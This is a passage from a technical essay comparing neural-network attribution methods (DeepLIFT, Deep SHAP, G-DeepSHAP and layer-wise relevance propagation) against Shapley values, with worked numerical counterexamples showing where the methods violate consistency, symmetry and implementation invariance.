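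The Rescale scores still give $g(z')=0+5z'_1+0z'_2$. This function correctly gives 5 when only the first feature is present, but gives 0 instead of the network's 4 when only the second is. Shrikumar and colleagues made no claim about these cases. Lundberg and Lee added $g$ later, and DeepLIFT supplies only the scores, which have the right total.

DeepLIFT's scores usually don't add up to a difference in the final probability, because the method is usually applied to an earlier quantity. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the sigmoid's input is $x_1+x_2$ and the reference output is 0.5. If DeepLIFT explains the sigmoid's output, the first feature scores 0.5 at (100, 0), where the output is almost exactly 1. At (100, 100) the output is still almost exactly 1, but each feature scores only 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining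 the sigmoid's input instead, so that a second piece of evidence doesn't halve the score of the first. The scores then add up to the difference between that input and its reference value, and $f$ in the additive form has to mean the network without the sigmoid.

### Two networks for one function

The main objection to DeepLIFT comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), in which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients. They require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores. They show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate it, using these two networks:

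$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

If $x_1$ is at most 1, both return 0. If it is larger, both return $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. They are therefore the same function.

Moving from the reference (0, 0) to the input (3, 1) raises the output of both networks from 0 to 1. In network A, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The inner multipliers are 1, so the Rescale scores are (1.5, −0.5). In network B, the inner ReLU for $x_1$ turns a change of 3 into a change of 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, so the first feature gets $3\times\tfrac23\times1=2$ and the second gets −1. A version of relevance propagation that ignores biases when dividing a neuron's relevance gives the same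 scores for both networks.

The difference comes from where the network subtracts 1. Network A does this after combining the two features, so the resulting loss of slope affects both, while network B does it before combining them, so the loss affects only the first. Derivatives avoid this problem because the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole function however it is broken into steps. DeepLIFT instead uses slopes over a finite distance. At a neuron with several inputs, the slope depends on their combined change, and Rescale applies that one slope to each input.

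RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, which are also the Shapley values. It passes this test but fails others, including one based on the sickness example. Each of these two networks returns 0 with neither symptom, 5 with one and 2 with both:

$$5x_1+5x_2-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad 5x_1+5x_2-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2).$$

For a patient with both symptoms, the ReLU outputs 1 in either network. In the first network, DeepLIFT divides this equally between fever and cough, so each gets $5-4=1$. In the second, it attributes two thirds to fever, so fever gets $5-\tfrac{16}{3}=-\tfrac13$ and cough gets $\tfrac73$. The Rescale and RevealCancel rules give the same results here because all the terms in the ReLU have the same sign. Fever therefore counts as evidence for sickness in the first network and against it in the second, although both networks give the same output for every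 possible patient.

| Network | Input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (5, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3)$ | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | (1.67, 0.83, −0.50) | (1.83, 0.83, −0.67) |
| The same, with an extra neuron that computes $x_1-x_3$ | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) | (1.83, 0.83, −0.67) |
| A | (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
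| B | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Sickness, first network | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sickness, second network | (1, 1) | (−0.33, 2.33) | (−0.33, 2.33) | (1, 1) |

In the third row, the extra neuron only adds and subtracts, but RevealCancel's attributions still change because the rule now receives the positive total $x_1-x_3$ instead of a positive and a negative term.

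These examples show that Rescale and RevealCancel both violate consistency. If two networks have the same outputs, each feature has the same marginal contributions in both, so consistency requires it to get the same score in both. The two rules also violate symmetry, because fever and cough have equal marginal contributions in the second sickness network but get different scores.

Consistency is stricter than implementation invariance. The two sickness networks give the same outputs on all four on/off inputs but different outputs at some values in between, for example when fever is 0.5. Integrated gradients follows a path through these in-between values, so it gives (1, 1) for one network and (−0.33, 2.33) for the other, even though it satisfies implementation invariance. The Shapley value uses only the four on/off outputs, so it gives both networks the same attributions.

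DeepLIFT could be defended on the grounds that networks A and B reach their output differently, and somebody studying how a particular network works might want scores that reflect this. But for a user who wants to know how the prediction depends on the features, the scores can change when an engineer rewrites the network without changing any prediction. The defence also abandons the setting of Theorem 1, in which scores depend only on the function and the input.

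The problem disappears for Rescale in one common case, when a ReLU network has no biases and the reference is zero. Every ReLU then has a multiplier of 1 or 0, the same as its gradient, so the scores equal gradient times input. The gradient depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. Any such network for the maximum therefore gives (5, 0) at this input, though these scores are still not the Shapley values.

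### Exact for linear models

Lundberg and Lee assume independent features and a linear network when they argue that DeepLIFT with an average reference approximates SHAP values. Their argument relies heavily on linearity. For a linear model, DeepLIFT multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. The result is the feature's Shapley value, but with the same reference it is also the feature's integrated gradient and leave-one-out value.

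DeepLIFT is exact for linear models, but so are many other methods, so this property does little to distinguish it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) similarly shows that several attribution methods reduce to Shapley values when the model is linear. A network with only linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, and people use deep networks for nonlinear problems.

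The assumption also covers two different approximations. The first concerns what "missing" means, and replaces the average output over many possible values of a missing feature with the output at the average value. The second concerns how to divide the credit, and passes scores back through non-linear neurons as if each had a single slope. A user could fix the first by choosing a better reference, but not the second.

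Without linearity, the error can be much larger than the output being explained. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at (100, 99), with a reference of zeros, the output is 1. Rescale gives (100, −99), while the Shapley values are (50.5, −49.5), so each Rescale score is off by 49.5. Both pairs sum to 1, so checking local accuracy would not reveal the error.

DeepLIFT's accuracy as an approximation therefore has to be measured on non-linear networks. The 2019 paper did this to introduce its own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which estimates the effect of adding a feature to a random set of others by passing a description of the uncertainty through the network. Its estimates were closer to the Shapley values than those of the backpropagation methods, which the paper calls "fast but coarse" approximators. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports the same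 ranking for DeepLIFT and attributes DeepLIFT's bias to the chain rule and the approximations made at each layer. It is thus fair to call DeepLIFT an approximation of the Shapley value, though not necessarily an accurate one.

### Shapley values for the parts

Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP to bring DeepLIFT closer. The idea is to compute exact Shapley values for each small component of the network, where this is cheap, and combine them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. If a component $h$ has inputs $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, the multiplier of an input is

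$$m_{a_j\to h}=\frac{\phi_j(h,a)}{a_j-\mathbb{E}[a_j]},$$

so that the average activation serves as the reference. Deep SHAP multiplies these back to the input features as before. In the 2017 paper the last step has an approximation sign, with the note "linear approximation".

The approximation is needed because Shapley values of the parts do not combine into Shapley values of the whole. Take the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with every feature at 1 and a reference of zeros. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. Suppose the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, then multiplies the result by $x_3$. When two numbers go from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2 in their product. (The 2016 version of DeepLIFT already divides products this way, though it does not mention Shapley.) The second step therefore gives 1/2 to $x_3$ and 1/2 to $x_1x_2$, and the first step divides that second half equally,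 so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/4 each and no feature gets 1/3.

Deep SHAP explains every component exactly and its scores have the right total, but they are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). These scores average over only the orders in which $x_3$ never comes between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network multiplied $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, the scores would be (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so Deep SHAP's scores, like DeepLIFT's, depend on how the network is built.

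The result also depends on the size of the components. If the whole network is treated as one component, Deep SHAP is exact but takes as much computation as the full Shapley calculation. Lundberg and Lee had quick solutions for weighted sums, functions of a single input, and maximum units. For weighted sums, the rule is the same as DeepLIFT's, as a NIPS reviewer pointed out. For functions of a single input, that input gets credit for the whole change in output, which is the Rescale rule. Except at maximum units, Deep SHAP is therefore DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and an average reference.

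Deep SHAP's attributions for the maximum of 5 and 4 depend on how the network computes the maximum. With a built-in maximum unit and a reference of zeros, Deep SHAP gives the Shapley values, (3, 2). If the maximum is instead built from a weighted sum and a ReLU, Deep SHAP gives (5, 0). For that network, RevealCancel, the rule DeepLIFT had adopted because of SHAP, gives (3, 2).

Max SHAP, the fast solution for maximum units, goes through the inputs in sorted order, so it takes a number of steps proportional to $M^2$ rather than $M2^M$. It would have been a real addition, because DeepLIFT's designers had listed maximum units as an open problem, but the version submitted to NIPS was wrong. A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper gave a counterexample with inputs 10 and 6 and reference values 9 and 0. The maximum rises from 9 on the reference to 10 on the actual inputs. The first input should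 get all the credit for this increase of 1, because the second never exceeds 9 and so never affects the output, but the submitted algorithm gave the second input 3.

The algorithm wrongly ignored the reference values of inputs that had not yet been added. The reviewer thought the tests had covered only cases where all the inputs had the same reference value. Those cases are common with an all-black reference image, but an average image generally has different values in different places. The reviewer did not consider the algorithm central to the paper, and noted in a revised review that the authors had corrected the problems.

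### An average reference or many references

Five years later, Hugh Chen and two of SHAP's creators said that the 2017 paper had introduced Deep SHAP too briefly and informally to make clear exactly what the method involves. They define Deep SHAP as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with the average of background inputs as the reference, and they argue that this reference is wrong for non-linear models.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the explained input 2, and the background inputs −2 and 2. The background inputs average 0, so the base value is 0 and the feature scores 2. But the model's average output over the background is 1. Explaining the prediction against each background input separately gives the feature a score of 2 against −2 and 0 against 2, so its average score is 1 and the base value is 1. Only this second calculation fits the definition of $\phi_0$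 as the average prediction.

Chen and colleagues prove the general version: if features are replaced independently, the Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values against single references. This average can differ from the Shapley value against the average reference, although the two are equal in cases such as linear models. Their revised method, G-DeepSHAP, therefore averages over many references. Averaging over references predates the proof. DeepLIFT's designers did it with shuffled DNA sequences in 2017, and a 2019 workshop version of Chen and colleagues' work, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, describes Deep SHAP as generally using a set of background samples.

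The choice of reference affects which pixels get credit in an image. With an all-black reference, a black pixel matches its reference, so it gets no credit however much the model relies on it. Chen and colleagues explained an image network once with a black reference and once with 1,000 random training images as references. With the training images, dark pixels got a large share of the credit.

The choice of references also affects what the scores measure. In a model that predicts death within 15 years, age and sex had high scores for a 74-year-old man when he was compared with a sample of the general population. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Both sets of scores are reasonable, but a doctor would probably want the second, and this seems a better reason to think carefully about references than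 any theorem.

Averaging removes only one of the two errors, because each calculation against a single reference still uses the Rescale rule. G-DeepSHAP therefore remains a biased estimate of the Shapley values. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased and that the method need not satisfy implementation invariance. Their proof that the method is exact covers only the case where every component is linear.

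Their main evidence that the bias is tolerable comes from ablation tests, which replace the highest-scoring features with reference values and record how the output changes. In one test, the model was a neural network feeding a set of decision trees, which together recognised handwritten zeros. Replacing the top-scoring tenth of the pixels changed the output more with G-DeepSHAP's scores than with those of Kernel SHAP or LIME, and about as much as with Shapley sampling. G-DeepSHAP was also about ten times faster than these methods. Since Kernel SHAP estimates the exact values from samples, its lower result probably reflects sampling error. The test does not measure how far G-DeepSHAP's scores are from the exact ones.

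Chen and colleagues recommend the method for debugging models and finding leads, and suggest exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. They note that passing attributions backwards, unlike Kernel SHAP, can explain a series of models whose owners keep them secret from each other. For example, a bank's lending model may use a credit score and a fraud score that other companies compute with secret models. Kernel SHAP would have to query all three models together. With G-DeepSHAP, the bank can explain its own model and send each company the attribution for that company's score. Each company can then divide this attribution among its own features without revealing its model, provided that all three use the same references.

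## Layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT explains the difference between a network's output on a given input and its output on a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation is defined without a reference. It distributes the output itself backwards through the layers, so that each input receives a share. Lundberg and Lee briefly argue that the method belongs in the additive class because it equals DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero. This argument works for networks without biases, but most networks have them.

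### Sharing out the output

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed the method for image classifiers that return a positive number when they detect an object and a negative one when they don't. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output $f(x)$. Every neuron $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ into messages $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ to the neurons $i$ that feed it, and the relevance of a neuron is the sum of the messages it receives:

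$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The left-hand equation is the conservation rule. If it holds at every neuron, each layer has the same total relevance, and the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$.

In the additive form, this means a base value of 0. Bach and colleagues interpret an output of 0 as the point where the classifier is most uncertain, but it need not be the output for an image with its features missing. They also stress that the method needs no input other than the one it explains. The mapping $h_x$, which gives missing features the value 0, is therefore Lundberg and Lee's addition.

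Conservation, like local accuracy, does not determine most of the scores. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this. They define the method as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, and they give an example of a bad algorithm that satisfies them. It divides the output of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each term, so every feature's score has the same sign as the prediction. For $2x_1-x_2$ at the input (2, 1), it gives scores of (2.4, 0.6), although the second feature lowers the output.

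### Four rules

The rules that people use all start from the amount that neuron $i$ sends forward to neuron $j$. Write this as $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$, where $x_i$ is the activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight, and let $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$ be the total including the bias. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these amounts:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$, to keep the denominator away from zero:

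$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The constant absorbs some relevance, so conservation no longer holds exactly. The alpha-beta rule avoids this loss by treating positive and negative amounts separately,

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\Bigl(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\Bigr)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,$$

where $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the sums of the positive and negative parts, including the bias. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign between the fractions and require $\alpha+\beta=1$, which is the same rule with the sign of $\beta$ reversed.) The gamma rule came later. It enlarges the positive weights before dividing:

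$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j}+\gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j .$$

With $\gamma=0$ and no bias this is the basic rule, and with a very large $\gamma$ negative amounts stop mattering.

The table applies the rules to a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$, at the input (2, 1). The two features send it 4 and −1, so its output is 3. (This and the other worked numbers below are own calculations unless a source is named.)

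| Rule | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=1$ | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=0.25$ | 3.75 | −0.75 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), reference (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Shapley, missing features at 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

Only the basic rule agrees with DeepLIFT. The scores (4, −1) are also the features' marginal contributions when the first feature is added first. The scores (3, 0) are the marginal contributions when the second feature is added first, because a negative input alone leaves the ReLU at 0. The Shapley values are the average of these two sets of scores. The scores (6, −3) do not match either order or their average, since the first feature never adds more than 4 to the output.

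The mismatch is more serious without the ReLU. The model is then linear, and DeepLIFT, the Shapley value and gradient times input all give (4, −1), but the alpha-beta rule still gives (3, 0) or (6, −3). Lundberg and Lee's argument that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values relies on linear models, and the alpha-beta rule doesn't return Shapley values even for a linear model.

### Why people mix the rules

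Practitioners often use different rules for different layers of a network. For tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=1$ to the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below it. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, report that the epsilon rule works well on language, while other rules work better for convolutional layers in image models.

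The alpha-beta and epsilon rules are used mostly to reduce noise. A neuron deep in an image network may receive large positive and negative amounts that nearly cancel, and the basic rule then passes back large scores of opposite sign. If a neuron receives 100 and −99 and outputs 1, the basic rule gives (100, −99), while the alpha-beta rule with $\beta=0$ gives (1, 0). The epsilon rule instead reduces the relevance passed back by neurons whose totals are close to zero. With $\varepsilon=1$, a neuron whose total is 10 passes back 91% of its relevance, but one whose total is 0.1 passes back only 9%.

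This damping can also matter when relevance scores are used in training. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, train classifiers with a penalty on any relevance that falls on the background of an image, so that a network for chest X-rays can't rely on marks left by a particular hospital. They use the epsilon rule in every layer except the first, which uses a different rule. They report that training with these scores converged even for very deep networks, while training with gradient times input did not.

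A rule with $\beta=0$ ignores negative amounts, which can carry information. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that weather often reflects a balance of opposing tendencies, and that such a rule discards one side of it. They suggest that these rules may still suit a search for the drivers of a heatwave or heavy rainfall. This is reasonable practical advice, but because different rules give different scores, "relevance propagation" doesn't name a single set of scores that Definition 1 could include or exclude.

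### Gradient times input

Lundberg and Lee credit their one-line argument to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who state it more carefully. They write that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation "give similar results" if all reference activations are zero, which happens when all biases and reference inputs are zero. They add that biases are often not zero in practice, and give this as the reason DeepLIFT does better. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP paper replaces "similar" with "equivalent" and omits the remark about biases.

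The 2016 paper does prove an equivalence, but with gradient times input. It assumes piecewise linear activation functions, the basic rule with the bias in the denominator, and an $\varepsilon$ that goes to zero. The denominator for an active ReLU is then the neuron's own activation. If neuron $i$ feeds neurons $j$, which feed an output neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k=x_k$, the relevance of $i$ is

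$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_iw_{ij}}{x_j}\cdot\frac{x_jw_{jk}}{x_k}\cdot x_k=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}w_{jk}.$$

The intermediate activations cancel, leaving a sum over the active neurons, which is the gradient. The cancellation also removes the division by small numbers that the epsilon rule guards against, so one can compute the gradient without the rule.

The condition "piecewise linear" is slightly too broad, because the proof works only if each linear piece runs through the origin, as the two pieces of a ReLU do. For example, if an activation function returns its input up to a ceiling of 1, its gradient at an input of 2 is 0, but the basic rule still passes back the whole output.

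Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, state the result more generally. They show that several methods follow the ordinary chain rule for gradients, except that each replaces the derivative of the activation function $\sigma$ with something else:

| Method | Replacement for $\sigma'(z)$ | Multiplied by |
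|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| Relevance propagation (epsilon rule) | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $\bigl(\sigma(z)-\sigma(\bar z)\bigr)/(z-\bar z)$ | $x_i-\bar x_i$ |

The bars mark values on the reference input. The proof for relevance propagation is an induction from the output downwards, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to neglect. Suppose that in some layer each neuron's relevance is $R_j=x_jM_j$, where $M_j$ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$. This is true of the output neuron, with $M=1$. The rule sends $x_iw_{ij}R_j/z_j$ to neuron $i$, and since $x_j/z_j$ is $\sigma(z_j)/z_j$, the messages add up to

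$$R_i=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{\sigma(z_j)}{z_j}\,M_j .$$

The sum is the modified derivative one layer further down, so the same form holds there.

The conditions for equality follow from the table. For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ equals the gradient, which gives the 2016 result. Relevance propagation equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and $\sigma(0)=0$, because the zero input then leaves every neuron at 0. A tanh network can meet these conditions, but its relevance scores can still differ from gradient times input. At $z=2$, $\tanh(z)/z$ is 0.48 and the gradient is 0.07.

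A sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so it fails the condition. At $z=0.01$, the ratio of its output to its input is about 50, while its gradient is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid neurons, and they suspect that this ratio is the cause. Their result does not cover the alpha-beta rule or DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule.

In a small numerical check, Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network to predict the Lorenz-63 system, a three-equation model of chaos used in meteorology, and correlated the scores of several methods across 500 states. The epsilon and gamma rules each had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the correlation was 0.68, although that rule replaced the epsilon rule in only one layer. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients formed a separate group. Part of that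 separation may come from the reference, because the Shapley values used the system's mean state and the propagation rules have a built-in reference of zero.

### What one bias does

For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 2 at the input (2, 1). The basic rule gives the features 2 and 1 and leaves −1 on the bias, so the features' scores add up to 3 instead of 2. DeepLIFT with the reference (0, 0) divides the output in proportion to the inputs, which gives (4/3, 2/3). The Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2), because the first feature raises the output by 1 when it is added first and by 2 when it is added second, while the second feature raises it by 0 when added first and by 1 when added second.

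DeepLIFT's formula gives (2, 1) only if the references of both features and of their weighted sum, bias included, are all set to 0. No input produces this combination, because the weighted sum is −1 when both features are 0. Shrikumar and colleagues take all references from a run on one reference input, so "DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons fixed to zero" is in general not DeepLIFT.

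The base value is also a problem. Local accuracy would require $\phi_0=-1$, since $-1+2+1=2$, but a ReLU never returns −1, and for the input (0, 0) it returns 0. The required constant also changes with the input, because at (0.5, 0) the ReLU is off and the bias gets no relevance.

Bach and colleagues recognize that biases absorb relevance, and suggest passing the bias's share on to the inputs "if necessary". The table compares several ways to do this for a negative and a positive bias (own calculations).

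| Method, at the input (2, 1) | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, output 2 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$, output 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (2, 1), bias −1 | (2, 1), bias 1 |
| Basic rule, bias share divided equally | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Basic rule, bias left out of the denominator | (1.33, 0.67) | (2.67, 1.33) |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 1), bias 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), reference (0, 0) | (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 1) |
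| Shapley, missing features at 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) |

The 2017 sentence is correct under one reading if the basic rule leaves the bias out of the denominator. Fixing the outputs of all neurons at zero and computing the weighted sums from them turns DeepLIFT's formula into this version of the rule. With a negative bias, this version also agrees with real DeepLIFT, because the neuron outputs 0 when both features are missing. But with a positive bias they disagree, because the neuron outputs 1 when both features are missing and this version attributes that 1 to the features.

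Dividing the bias's share equally gives the Shapley values in the first column, but not in general. At (3, 0.5) it gives (2.5, 0), while the Shapley values are (2.25, 0.25). It also violates missingness, since at (2, 0) the absent second feature would get −0.5. The four rules otherwise satisfy missingness because a feature with the value 0 contributes nothing to the next layer. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta=0$ matches DeepLIFT in both columns, but in the earlier example with a negative weight, the basic rule matched instead.

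In a network with more than one neuron, the basic rule and DeepLIFT can disagree completely. For non-negative features, the earlier sum with a ceiling of 1 equals $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$. At (1, 1) the ReLU outputs 0, so the basic rule gives both features 0, as the gradient did, and assigns all of the relevance to the output's bias. DeepLIFT gave each feature half.

In the sickness example with both symptoms present, the basic rule applied to the network $5x_1+5x_2-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ gives fever and cough −3 each and assigns 8 to the bias. Fitting only the inputs nearest to the patient gave the same explanation earlier, with 8 as the base value. Replacing the ReLU with $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$ leaves all four outputs unchanged, but the rule then gives fever −11, cough −3 and the bias 16. Like DeepLIFT, the basic rule therefore violates consistency and symmetry. Neither base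 value equals the output for someone with no symptoms, which is 0.

The rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives (1, 1) in both networks, which are the Shapley values. It ignores the ReLU because the ReLU enters the output with a negative weight, so the scores would be the same whatever the ReLU computed, as long as the output stayed at 2.

Keeping the bias in the denominator has the advantage that, in ReLU networks, the basic rule equals gradient times input and so satisfies implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT does not. Networks A and B compute the same function, and the rule gives both the scores (3, −1), though these don't add up to the output of 1.

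### A root for every neuron

Defenders of relevance propagation can appeal to deep Taylor decomposition, which Grégoire Montavon and co-authors published in 2017, so they don't need relevance propagation to approximate Shapley values. Deep Taylor decomposition treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and expands it around a nearby root, a point $\tilde x$ at which the relevance is zero. For a ReLU neuron, the first-order terms $w_{ij}(x_i-\tilde x_i)$ are the messages.

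The root determines the rule. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$ at (2, 1), the root (0, 0) gives the terms 4 and −1, as the basic rule does. The root (0.5, 1), which changes only the feature with a positive weight, gives 3 and 0, as the alpha-beta rule does with $\beta=0$. The terms 6 and −3 require the root (−1, −2), which is hard to defend for a neuron that receives its inputs from other ReLUs, because those inputs are never negative (own calculations).

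Bassi and colleagues say that deep Taylor decomposition justifies the basic rule, the epsilon rule, the alpha-beta rule with $\beta=0$ and a special rule for the first layer. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the mathematics of the general alpha-beta rule remains an open problem under the decomposition. Ancona and colleagues object that the decomposition assumes the input contains no negative evidence and so produces only positive scores.

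A root serves much the same purpose as a reference in DeepLIFT, but deep Taylor decomposition lets each neuron have its own root, and no single input has to produce all the roots. This seems a fair way to explain what each neuron responds to, but Definition 1 needs one mapping $h_x$ for the whole network, and separate roots don't provide one.

### Transformers

The rules above assume weighted sums followed by activation functions. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations together. Their attention layers use the text to compute a weight for each word, then multiply that weight by a vector representing the word. Layer-wise relevance propagation therefore needs a rule for products, and Arras and colleagues compare two such rules.

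The older version treats the attention weight as a constant and passes all the relevance to the vector. A newer variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the attention weight and the vector. This equal split gives each factor its Shapley value when missing factors are set to 0. The older rule corresponds to always adding the attention weight first, instead of averaging over both orders.

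As with Deep SHAP, the match doesn't extend to the whole network. AttnLRP also has to propagate the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax, where it uses gradient times input. The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Because the weights are positive even when all the inputs are 0, the softmax behaves as if it had a bias, and some relevance is lost. For normalisation layers, the older rules treat the standard deviation as a constant.

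Arras and colleagues show that one can compute both versions as a modified gradient times input, which extends the 2017 result to a new architecture. The earlier condition still applies. They note that the word scores add up exactly to the model's output only if all the biases are zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero to check the code.

### A game with different players

*Playing the Network Backward* describes propagation as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues along a positive or negative weight, and taking a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's attribution is the total weight carried by the paths through it, counted with opposite signs for the two players. One version of the game yields the gradient. Another, in which the players randomize their choices,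 yields the whole alpha-beta family for ReLU networks at one setting of the randomness.

For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$ at (2, 1) receives 2 and 1 from the features and 1 from the bias. A path that leaves it along the positive route goes to the first feature with probability 1/2, goes to the second with probability 1/4, and ends at the bias with probability 1/4. Multiplying these probabilities by the output of 4 gives the features 2 and 1, as the rule with $\beta=0$ does (own calculation). The constant $\varepsilon$ corresponds to an option to stop in the game.

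The backward game covers the alpha-beta rule, which Ancona and colleagues left out. It has players and payoffs, but they don't link the rule to Shapley values, whose players are the features. In the backward game, features are only places where a path can end. The probabilities come from the activations for a single input, so the network never runs with a feature missing. *Playing the Network Backward* calls the game behind SHAP "distinct, complementary". Since the backward game reproduces the alpha-beta rule exactly, it also reproduces the scores (3, 0) and (6, −3) for the linear model $2x_1-x_2$, where the Shapley values are (4, −1).

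## Later frameworks that group the same methods

Several frameworks since 2017 have grouped explanation methods, and some cover more than the six in Lundberg and Lee's class. The number of methods covered is a poor measure of a framework's value, because the additive form fits anything that returns one number per feature. A framework is more informative if it excludes some methods and if membership has consequences that nobody had noticed before. The later frameworks differ a lot on both points, and most of those with strict conditions separate LIME from DeepLIFT and relevance propagation.

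### Removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, group methods that explain a model by measuring what changes when it loses some of its features. Two of the three authors had made the 2017 claim. A method in their class makes three choices:

- Removal: the method needs an output $f_x(S)$ for every set $S$ of features that remain. It may fill the gaps with zeros, grey pixels or values from the data, or train a new model without the missing features.
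- Behaviour: the method turns these outputs into the quantity $u(S)$ that it explains, such as the prediction, the error of the prediction, or the model's average error over a dataset.
- Summary: the method condenses $u$, which has a value for each of the $2^M$ sets, into scores or a short list of features. The Shapley value and leave-one-out both do this. Other methods search for a small set of features that keeps the prediction high.

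The choices are independent, so every combination is a possible method. Covert and colleagues describe 26 existing methods this way and tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. In a shorter version, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, they admit that the connections may raise questions about how novel some recent methods are.

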